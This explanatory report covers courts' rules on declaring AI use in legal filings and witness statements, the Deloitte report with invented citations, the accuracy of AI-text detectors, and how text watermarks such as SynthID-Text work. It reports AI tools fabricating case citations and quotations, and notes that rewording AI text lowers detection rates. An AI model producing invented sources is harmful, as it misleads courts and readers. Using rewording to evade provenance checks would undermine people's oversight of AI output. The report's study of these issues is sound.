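The judges in *Ayinde* also dealt with a solicitor, Abid Hussain, who had relied on legal research from his client. The client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a bank and another company, had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake cases was attributed to the judge who was deciding the application. Hussain had not known the citations were false, so the court did not treat him as in contempt, but it referred him to his regulator. He might have checked the citations if his client had told him about the AI, but he had a duty to check them either way.

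### Declaring AI use or relying on existing duties

Courts that require declarations ask for quite different things. The CJC collected several examples before making its own proposals for England and Wales.

| Court | What people must state about AI |
|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | That AI generated content in the document |
| Northern District of Texas | On the first page of a brief, that they used generative AI; which parts, if the judge asks |
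| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | That they used AI, which tool, how and where, and that they verified every citation |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | In witness statements, that AI did not generate the content; in arguments prepared with AI, that the citations are real, accurate and relevant |
| Singapore's courts | Nothing in advance, but a court may ask whether they followed its AI guidance |
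| English and Welsh civil courts (proposed) | Nothing in lawyers' own documents; declarations from witnesses of fact and experts |

The Canadian rule dates from December 2023. It originally required the declaration to appear in the document's first paragraph, according to Pharma in Brief (2024). A revised notice from the Federal Court of Canada (2024) lets people limit the declaration to the paragraphs that AI helped to prepare. The declaration is meant only to notify the judge and the other side that AI was involved "so that they can govern themselves accordingly", for example by checking the citations more carefully.

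Many people apparently did not comply. About ten months after the first notice, the court posted YouTube videos in which judges explained the requirement, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. In June 2025, the court warned that people who failed to declare AI use could be ordered to pay costs, as Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* reports.

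The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman objected to the first notice when it appeared, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*. He accepted that courts had reason to worry about invented material, but saw no convincing reason for a declaration once a person had properly verified the text. The CJC added practical objections in its interim report of February 2026. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so lawyers may struggle to say when they have used it. A declaration could also cause delay by prompting arguments about which uses count.

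A declaration of AI use helps a judge only if it distinguishes riskier documents from safer ones. The judge learns little from a declaration if nearly all lawyers use AI and declare it, and can't be reassured by a missing one if many lawyers ignore the rule. Lawyers who don't check their citations may also be among the least likely to read a court's notice on AI. These objections are weaker for people representing themselves, who make most of the recorded errors and have no professional duty that the court can rely on instead.

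Requiring lawyers to certify that their citations are real addresses the problem more directly than requiring them to disclose AI use. Judge Arteaga requires both. One American state changed its court rules in 2026 so that filings must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Certification largely repeats what lawyers must already do, and a careless lawyer may sign without checking. But it prompts a check just before filing, and an opponent can show that the certificate is false by looking up the case.

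In April, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice to the Profession* (2026) announced a practice note that allows people to use generative AI responsibly and in keeping with their existing legal and professional obligations. The CJC's final report, published in October that year, rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in their own arguments or to identify their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It recommended a new practice direction, a set of procedural instructions, to bring together the courts' existing approach. The rule committee has not yet adopted it.

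The CJC had worried in February that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Naming a reputable tool gave little reassurance anyway. The UNC Law Library cites 2025 research in which specialist legal research tools, designed to retrieve real documents before answering, still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may be more accurate, but a lawyer still has to read the cases.

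### When a witness's words are evidence

The Civil Justice Council proposes that witnesses of fact should have to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). It would treat witnesses differently from barristers because a witness's own words are evidence of what they remember, while a barrister can adopt an argument that someone else wrote. English civil courts already expect a statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable.

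Lawyers usually write witness statements after interviewing the witness, so the words are often partly theirs. The interim report would have stopped them from using AI even to rephrase what the witness said. It warned that, without a record of the interview, nobody could tell what the software had changed. The same is true when a solicitor improves a sentence by hand. The final report focuses on the effect of using AI, which seems the better test but will be hard to apply. Changing "I think it was him" to "it was him" plainly affects the evidence, but reordering two paragraphs may also affect it if a hesitant account then seems more certain.

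Under the CJC's plan, experts may use AI but must explain any influence it has on the substance of their report in enough detail for the other side to test it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, an American case about deepfakes, an expert on AI and misinformation drafted a report with AI and cited academic articles that did not exist. About a fifth of the respondents to a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a British judge told experts to be open about their AI use, in line with the CJC's recommendation.

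### What a translator certifies

English civil procedure requires an English translation of any witness statement in a foreign language, and the translator must certify that the translation is accurate. The certificate does not record who or what produced the first draft. A translator can therefore sign honestly after checking a machine's version against the original line by line and correcting it, but not after only checking that the English reads smoothly, or without knowing the original language.

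The CJC's interim report asked whether courts need to know any more once a translator has accepted responsibility. They may not need to when the risk is invented cases, because the other side can look those up. A translation is harder to check because the judge and the opposing lawyers may not read the original language. They may then have to trust the translator's certificate, and a mistake may not be visible in the English.

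Small words can matter a great deal in legal documents. Suppose a machine translating an asylum seeker's account of her escape changes "I" to "we". The statement would then seem to contradict an interview in which she said she was alone, and a judge might conclude that she was lying. A note that a machine made the first draft would give her lawyer a reason, which the translation certificate alone would not, to have a second person compare the two texts.

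The CJC also suggested that courts might accept publicly available machine translation if the party names the tool and the other side can run the original through it. The CJC thought it would be unduly restrictive to allow this only for lawyers, because it would help people who cannot afford a translator. But the proposed check is weak, because the same tool may well make the same mistake twice. Using a different tool would be somewhat better, and asking a bilingual person to check the translation would be better than either.

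Language specialists at Canada's Federal Court now use AI tools to help translate its decisions, and a quality-control system checks that the translations reflect the original reasons and outcome. The court discloses this in a general policy, *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Deloitte's corrected report

A consultant's report to a government carries the firm's name, but it doesn't go before a judge who can punish false citations. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The 237-page report, published in July 2025, did not mention AI.

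Chris Rudge, an Australian academic who studies welfare, noticed that some of the report's sources did not exist. In late August, the Australian Financial Review reported the errors, which included citations of non-existent research papers and an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version dated 26 September. The new version disclosed the use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department licensed and hosted on its own cloud account, according to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*. Someone at the department may therefore have known that Deloitte was using AI, but readers of the July version had no way to know.

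Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value, CFO Dive reported. This amount cannot be treated as the penalty for failing to disclose AI. According to Newsday (2025), the department said some footnotes and references were wrong but the substance of the review stood, and Deloitte did not respond when asked whether AI had caused the errors.

Fortune reported that Deloitte maintained the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true of findings based on examining the computer system. But a reader who relied on the judge's supposed words was misled about the law, whether a person or a model invented them. An AI disclosure in July might have prompted the department to check the references before publication, although it could have checked them without one. In November 2025, Fortune reported that a second Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, also appeared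 to contain invented research.

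## Can a detector prove that a text was written by AI?

No detector can prove on its own that AI wrote a text. But the best detectors very rarely flag ordinary English prose written by people, so a flag from one of them is strong evidence that a model supplied much of the wording. The worst detectors flag almost everything. Even a correct flag doesn't show who used the AI, how they used it or whether a contract allowed it.

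### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking one of the likelier ones. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The older family of detectors runs a finished text through a model in the same way. At each token, the software records what probability the model had given to the one that actually came next. Averaging over all *N* tokens gives the text's entropy:

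entropy = −(1/*N*) × sum of log P(token | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity, the more common measure, is the exponential of entropy, so the two rise and fall together. After "She poured herself a cup of", the word "tea" adds little to the text's entropy, while the less predictable "gravel" adds a lot. AI text usually has lower entropy than human text because models tend to produce probable words.

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports an average entropy of 2.14 for Czech texts by GPT-4o and 3.30 for comparable human texts, mostly journalism. But human-written thesis abstracts averaged 2.34, so a cut-off that works for magazine articles would wrongly flag many abstracts as AI-written.

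Later detectors are designed to correct for this. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether the changes make it less probable. Changes to a model's own text nearly always lower its probability, because models generate probable wording, whereas changes to a person's text may raise or lower it. Binoculars, from 2024, uses two models and divides the text's perplexity under one of them by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio depends less on the subject.

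Binoculars rarely flags human writing as AI, but it misses many AI texts. In a 2025 test on magazine and newspaper articles, described below, it detected 67% of the AI articles at its more sensitive setting and 40% at its more cautious one.

### Learning from matched texts

The second family consists of classifiers, which learn the difference between human and AI writing from examples. Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how their company trains its detector:

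1. The developers collect texts that people wrote.
2. For each one, a model writes a counterpart on the same subject and of similar length.
3. The classifier adjusts its internal settings until it can tell the two groups apart.
4. The developers run it on many more human texts and collect those it wrongly flags. A model writes counterparts to these too, and the classifier trains again on both.

Matching the human and machine texts matters because a classifier will use any difference between them. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), which tested detectors on Kazakh, found that the machine texts were shorter than the human ones. The detectors therefore treated short length as evidence of AI and flagged short human texts most often.

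*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI text usually has no original to compare it with, so outsiders cannot check a detector's result against evidence. They can only ask how often the detector has been right about other texts.

### What does "100% AI" mean?

In May 2026 readers noticed that the detector Pangram scored Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" as 100% AI-generated. The story was one of five winners in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The organisers and the magazine Granta, which had published the story, stood by it, according to the Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026). Nazir was later cleared of misconduct, and the story won the overall prize.

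Detector companies define their percentages differently. GPTZero uses "100% AI" to express confidence that AI wrote the document as a whole, although many readers would take such a score to mean that AI wrote every sentence or that there is no chance of a mistake. In *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI*, Spero (2025) explained a 99% score from Pangram as 99% confidence that AI had produced some portion of the text. Compilatio, a French company, reports the portion of the text that resembles AI writing, according to its *How to interpret the score of texts potentially generated by AI*.

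Pangram has since changed its scale and now rates each section of a document for how much AI contributed. In version 3.3, a score of 0.75 or more counts as AI and 0.25 or less as human, with two grades of AI assistance in between. In version 4, the score is the probability that a text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that a text is certainly AI-assisted, or that it is equally likely to be fully AI-generated or fully human.

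The probability that an accused author used AI depends on these numbers and on the share of authors in the same position who use it, so none of these numbers is that probability.

### Tests by independent researchers

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, tested three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa. The researchers took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 novel excerpts, and had four AI models write counterparts. For each genre, they set each detector's threshold at the value that best separated the human and AI texts in the test. This makes the detectors look more accurate than they would be for a publisher, who has to choose a threshold without knowing whether the manuscript was written by AI.

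The research institute Epoch AI ran a harder test in June 2026, using newer models and each detector's default setting. The test included 495 passages from before 2022 by 99 well-known authors, and AI passages on various subjects. A third of the human passages were short fiction.

| Detector | Human novels flagged (Chicago) | AI novels missed (Chicago) | Human fiction flagged (Epoch) | AI fiction missed (Epoch) |
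|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0.5% | 0–3% | 0% | 1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0–0.6% | 10% | 1% |
| RoBERTa | 53% | 3–22% | Not tested | Not tested |

Originality.ai did far worse on human fiction in the Epoch test than in the Chicago one. The Chicago excerpts came from Project Gutenberg, which mainly holds books old enough to be out of copyright, and today's AI text may resemble modern short stories more closely than Victorian novels. Originality.ai had probably also changed its detector between the tests.

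The last column covers AI text from simple prompts. When the AI text resembled a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10% of passages across all genres and 25% of the scientific ones. Rewriting AI text also generally lowers detection rates, and two detectors failed to flag the invented wedding article at Wired. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence of human authorship than a good detector's flag is of AI use.

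*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) was a larger test than either of these. It compared Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose AI models on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Both caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the other detectors' results support the conclusion that near-zero false positive rates are possible.

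Commentators mocked Granta for asking the chatbot Claude whether AI wrote Nazir's story. That would have been a poor test in 2024, when GPT-4o labelled prose correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. By late 2026 the best general models matched Pangram, and unlike Pangram they can give reasons, though these can mislead. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it was too early for AI. On human texts that AI had reworded, its accuracy was 35% when it made this argument, compared with 80% overall.

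Cheap or free tools can be far worse. The Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Pangram scored every article 0% AI and Originality.ai never went above 1%, but Sidekicker.ai gave scores of 71% to 100%. ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion at 66%. The guild argues that experienced writers are especially likely to be falsely flagged because models were trained on polished prose. The Epoch test partly supports this for Originality.ai, but not for Pangram or GPTZero, which flagged none of the established authors.

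### The companies' own figures

Pangram says that version 4 of its detector makes one mistake per 24,000 documents, as The Decoder (2026) reported. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports an independent check in which Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, or about one in 10,000. Two errors are too few to contradict the company's figure.

The false positive rate varies with the kind of writing. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3* rates of 0.01% for long creative writing in English and 0.49% for poetry. They also warn that lists, reference sections and templated writing are more likely to cause errors.

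GPTZero disputes the Chicago results, saying that Jabarian and Imas read the wrong number from its software. In the company's own rerun, GPTZero came first, wrongly flagging about 0.1% of human texts and catching 99.3% of AI texts. Pangram's technical report puts Pangram first. Companies' rankings of their own detectors are weak evidence, especially when the test texts are public and the company could have trained on them.

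Open detectors can also do worse in use than in testing. The web study set the free version of Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. The detector then flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Menus and other repeated page elements seem to have triggered it. A publisher's manuscripts may differ from a test collection in other ways, so publishers should first try a detector on books they know people wrote.

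### Can people do better?

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was written by a human or by AI. Half were written by AI. Each article was under 1,000 words, and each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. The judges did not learn whether their answers were right.

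Four people who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, performed near chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used AI for writing did far better, and their majority vote misjudged only one of the 300 articles, which was written by AI.

The frequent users looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings. The inexperienced judges treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Many of the readers who accuse novelists online may be making the same mistake, so their certainty is weak evidence that a novel was written by AI.

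Even frequent users were unreliable when judging alone. One caught none of the 30 AI articles in the hardest batch, and another wrongly flagged nine of 30 human articles in a different batch. A publisher should so ask several experienced judges to read the text separately, without telling them about the accusation. The study paid $2 per judgement. At $2 per thousand words, five people could read an 80,000-word novel for about $800, which is little compared with the cost of wrongly cancelling a book. However, the main study did not test fiction.

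### Why rare cheating makes flags less reliable

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, and AI wrote 50 of them. The publisher's detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. On average, it will flag 47.5 of the AI manuscripts and 9.5 of the 950 human ones, so one in six of its 57 flags will be wrong.

If AI wrote only five manuscripts, the detector catches 4.75 of them on average but still flags about ten of the 995 human ones. Now two flags in three are wrong, although the detector has not changed. In general, if *p* is the share of AI manuscripts, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate:

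share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

| AI manuscripts per 1,000 | False positive rate | Expected flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 57 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 1% | 14.7 | 2 in 3 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 47.6 | 1 in 500 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 4.8 | 1 in 50 |

The difference between a false positive rate of 1% and one of 0.01% matters greatly in practice, but a small test cannot show it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human-written texts. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would get the same result about one time in seven.

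Repeated testing raises the risk of a false positive. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, testing 20 chapters of an entirely human-written novel separately gives an 18% chance of at least one flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) observed this effect in university applications, where each applicant submitted several essays and the false positive rate was higher per applicant than per essay. An accuser who posts one flagged excerpt should say how many others were tested and not flagged.

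A second detector helps if its errors have different causes. Among 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, the free Pangram model and Binoculars both wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Agreement between two such detectors is much stronger evidence than a result from one. Using two versions of Pangram helps less, because they tend to miss the same AI texts.

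Disagreement between detectors is harder to interpret. Sara O'Keefe had two results that cleared *Wild Horse Country* before a publisher's detector flagged it. That flag would outweigh both results if the third detector had a near-zero false positive rate and the others often missed AI text, but it should have counted for nothing if the detector was as poor as Sidekicker.ai. Anyone who cites a detector result should therefore name the detector and its version.

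### When a person and a model both wrote the text

The texts discussed so far each had one author, but much real writing has more than one. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) observes that researchers have no settled definition of AI-generated text once people edit it or mix it with their own writing.

Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to score Pangram on human texts that AI had revised. Their test data counted all such texts as AI prose, including a set in which the AI had typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the changes pass a certain level. The two definitions require different answers for the same text, so the researchers left Pangram out of that part of the test. The best general model matched the test data's labels on 81% of these texts.

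*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which people certainly wrote. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% of the abstracts after a light AI edit. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. Such a flag correctly indicates that AI altered the text, but it would be badly misleading as evidence that AI wrote the paper.

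The result can also depend on which model edited the text, so two equally honest authors could get opposite results. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai correctly classified 90% of human articles after light polishing by Claude Sonnet 4, but only 23% after light polishing by GPT-4o.

Among the publisher's 1,000 manuscripts, flags for light AI editing could easily outnumber the false positives. Suppose 200 of the human authors had used AI for light editing, which Amazon's rules allow without a declaration, and the detector flagged 64% of their books. That would add 128 flags to the 47 or 48 for AI-written manuscripts. Most flagged authors would have done nothing that Amazon requires them to declare.

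More detailed labels only partly solve this. GPTZero and Pangram both offer a "mixed" category, but the admissions study found much higher false positive rates on essays written before ChatGPT when it counted "mixed" results as AI use. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, reports that detectors also do badly when human and AI sentences alternate or when a person has edited the AI's sentences.

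AI translation is another mixed case, and detectors are poor at finding it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the leading Kazakh detector flagged only 7.9% of machine translations from Russian, and that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the tool's intended use. Pangram's own tests count a flag on human writing that has been through Google Translate as a false positive, although that flag would be correct for a reader who wants to know whether a person translated a novel.

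Language affects detection even when a text has a single author. In the web study, Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in a collection of languages other than English, while the free version caught 36% and Binoculars 15%. Models from 2023 generated the AI texts, so the figures may not apply to current models. Still, a finding that a novel contains no AI text deserves less trust if the novel is in French or Japanese than if it is in English.

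### Are second-language writers at greater risk?

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL English exam and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but only 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same fifth of the TOEFL essays.

Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to low perplexity. Someone with a limited English vocabulary tends to choose common words, which a language model can easily predict. In the study, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), they also used ChatGPT to simplify the words in the American essays, and the detectors then flagged more of them. That fits their explanation, but AI had also edited those essays.

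Al Ali and colleagues ran the same essays through a newer commercial detector, Plagramme. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The gap was smaller than in 2023 but still serious. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is, so predictable wording no longer explained the errors.

The researchers found no consistent bias against learners of Czech. Learners' essays had higher entropy than native speakers' essays, probably because Czech has complex word endings and learners' mistakes made the text less predictable. Plagramme flagged 2% of one set of learners' essays and 1% of comparable native ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

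*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic documents by second-language authors, each paired with a professionally edited version. On the unedited versions from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 free detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest predictability measures. Human editing raised the rate for one detector from 25% to 32% and lowered it for another from 17% to 8%. The study included no native writers, so it shows that style affects the results but not how large the bias against second-language writers is.

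Pangram reports no false positives on Liang's 91 essays, but those essays have been public since 2023, and Masrour and colleagues themselves caution that companies can train on published tests. Turnitin says its detector's gap in false positives between native and second-language writers appears only in texts shorter than 300 words. If so, second-language novelists are at less risk of being wrongly flagged than second-language exam candidates, but independent tests on long texts would be better evidence.

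Even a detector without this bias could burden second-language writers more, because they more often use AI to correct their English, and detectors often flag text corrected this way. If a journal permits such help, the unfairness would come from treating the flag as proof of misconduct.

### What a score can justify

Scores are most useful for estimates across thousands of documents, such as the newspaper audit, because researchers can correct for the detector's errors.

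Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organisation screening manuscripts first decide how many false accusations it will accept. It might set a limit of 0.5%, adjust each detector's threshold to stay within it, and then compare how much AI text the detectors still catch. Pangram was the only detector in their test that could meet that limit without catching much less AI text. Screening works best when a flag leads only to a closer reading, since some flags will be wrong or will reflect permitted editing.

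If a detector with a proven low error rate flags a long English text, the publisher is also justified in questioning the author. It should share the detector's full report with the author and ask whether anyone who handled the manuscript used AI to edit it. It can also ask for dated drafts. If the author has none, the publisher may reasonably want more assurance before signing a contract.

Cancelling an existing contract or publicly accusing the author requires more evidence than a detector result. The Authors Guild says that publishers should never cancel a contract on the basis of a detector alone, and considers doing so a material breach. The Guild calls most detectors unreliable, which does not fit the results for the best ones, but its advice is still sound because even a correct finding that AI reworded a chapter cannot show whether the author broke a promise or the editor used AI without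 asking.

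## What can a text watermark show, and what can it not?

A text watermark can show that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words in a passage. It cannot show that a person wrote a text, or distinguish a chapter the model wrote from one it heavily edited. Detectors such as Pangram analyze the style of a text, while a watermark detector uses a secret key to look for a pattern that the model's developer put in the text.

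### Replacing chance with a key

After "The weather today was cold and", a language model might give "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, and a random number determines which word it uses. A watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the previous few words. The choice still looks random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation on the finished text, which still contains those previous words, and check whether the word choices fit the key more often than they would by chance.

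Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the source of the weather example, compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi can tell from a record of the moves that its digits were used. The watermark adds no hidden characters, so it survives copying and pasting.

### From Aaronson's proposal to SynthID-Text

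The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a text watermark while on leave at OpenAI and described it in a 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. In the simplest case, the model gives several words the same probability. The software uses a key to compute a number for each and picks the word with the highest. These numbers change with the preceding words, so the method favours no word overall. But the numbers for the chosen words add up to a total that would be very unlikely by chance. An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal.

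A company could instead store everything its model writes and search the archive later. Aaronson objected that answering such searches might reveal how other customers had used the model. A match would also mean little for text that anyone would write the same way, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

OpenAI never deployed the scheme. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor.

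*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method. At each step, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then raises the probability of the green words. A detector later counts the green words in a text. This method changes what the model tends to write, whereas Aaronson's changes only how the software draws from the model's probabilities.

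Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in Nature, can also leave the probabilities alone. It chooses each token by a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
2. It draws a set of candidate tokens using the model's usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times.
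3. The seed gives each candidate a bit, either 0 or 1.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and chance settles ties.
5. The winners go on to the next round, where the seed gives them new bits. The last one left becomes the next token.

A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates. Most of the published experiments used 30 rounds, which would take about a billion candidates, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing them all. In one test, the tournament made the model 0.57% slower.

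To check a text, the detector works out the bits again and averages them:

score = (1/*mT*) × sum of *g* over all *T* tokens and *m* rounds

Here *g* is the bit that a token had in a given round. It should average about 0.5 in unmarked text and somewhat more in marked text. The detector needs the key but not the model, so checking takes little compute. Each extra round helps less than the one before, because the earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice of tokens.

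### A tournament with one round

Suppose there is only one round, with two candidates, and they are different words half the time. (This is roughly the case with "grey" at 60% and "overcast" at 40%, where two draws differ 48% of the time.) If both candidates are the same word, that word has a 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so it has a 1 three-quarters of the time. Overall:

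share of 1s = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

In marked text, then, 62.5% of the chosen words carry a 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. Over 200 words that makes 125 ones instead of 100. The count in unmarked text varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the marked text is 3.5 standard deviations above what chance would produce. In general, for *n* words and candidates that differ a share *d* of the time:

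standard deviations above chance = *d*√*n* / 2

In the table, the last column assumes a detector that wrongly flags no more than 1% of unmarked texts.

| Marked text | Expected 1s | Expected by chance | Standard deviations above chance | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, candidates differ half the time | 125 | 100 | 3.5 | About 90% |
| 40 words, candidates differ half the time | 25 | 20 | 1.6 | About 20% |
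| 200 words, candidates differ a tenth of the time | 105 | 100 | 0.7 | About 5% |

The last row is typical of factual text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so both candidates are the same and the key cannot affect which word is chosen. A factual text with so little choice would need 5,000 words to give as strong a signal as 200 words of prose with freer word choice.

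Real watermarks provide more evidence per token, but length and subject affect them in the same way. At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). It did substantially worse on mathematics.

The EU's code of practice on marking AI content reportedly exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, so a book blurb or short product description could go unmarked. *Provenance, Not Proof*, an analysis from the United Nations University (UNU), attributes the exemption to the weak signal in short passages. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, gave a different reason: marking affects quality only in very short texts.

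### Who marks text, and who can check it

By December 2026 three large developers had begun to watermark text, but none had opened its detector to the public.

| Developer | Text that carries a mark | Who may use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's responses, since 2024 | People whose applications Google accepts |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
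| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, in a rollout announced in October 2026; elsewhere, only if a business customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Google announced its watermarking plans in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). It now watermarks most of its AI text, according to the Australian Computer Society.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry text marks. Thirteen do so without a stated exception:

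- Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2
- Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2
- Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5
- Sonnet 5 and 5.5
- Haiku 5.5

The other six (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not mark text reliably under some non-default settings. Supported models also mark text when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

OpenAI's own method, textGrain, leaves some ordinary randomness in each choice so that the model repeats itself less, but this also makes the mark harder to detect, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). OpenAI has not made marking a worldwide default, so text that a novelist in Chicago generates with ChatGPT will normally carry no watermark, while text from a current Claude model will. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking by region. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about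 how language models work, asked why a company could not mark text only for EU users. One reply was that a developer cannot know where a text will end up. OpenAI's rollout shows that a company can limit marking by region, but an American user's unmarked text can still reach European readers.

About 190 organisations have signed the code, including Meta and Microsoft. Signing commits a company to marking its output but doesn't show which of its products already carry a text mark. Developers had until 2 December to bring older systems into line with EU rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

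Of the disputed novels, *Shy Girl* appeared in February 2025, and Boréal received Thélyson Orélien's manuscript that September. Neither Claude nor ChatGPT had a text watermark then, so of the three companies' watermarks, a check could find only Google's in either book.

Publishers may struggle to get a text checked for a watermark, and ordinary readers can't use the detectors from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Anthropic's preview is open to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. Book publishers are not named, although some might qualify as media. Aaronson says Google has been "stingy" with access to its detector, which frustrates colleagues who want to check students' essays. OpenAI decides on access case by case, and says it kept its tool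 off the public web because the tool could miss watermarks or give false positives.

### Does marking harm the prose?

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the dispute set off by Anthropic's announcement in August 2026. Users objected that watermarking would make Claude's text worse, especially its code, and the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. Anthropic replied that watermarking had no practical effect on quality or content.

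The mathematics supports Anthropic's claim if each match has two candidates. Both are drawn from the model's usual probabilities, and the keyed bits are equally likely to favour either, so "grey" still wins 60% of the time when averaged over many seeds. SynthID-Text has a stronger setting, with more candidates in each match, that changes the model's word choices. Google says Gemini uses the neutral, two-candidate setting. Anthropic's description of its method implies the same setting, though outsiders cannot inspect the method.

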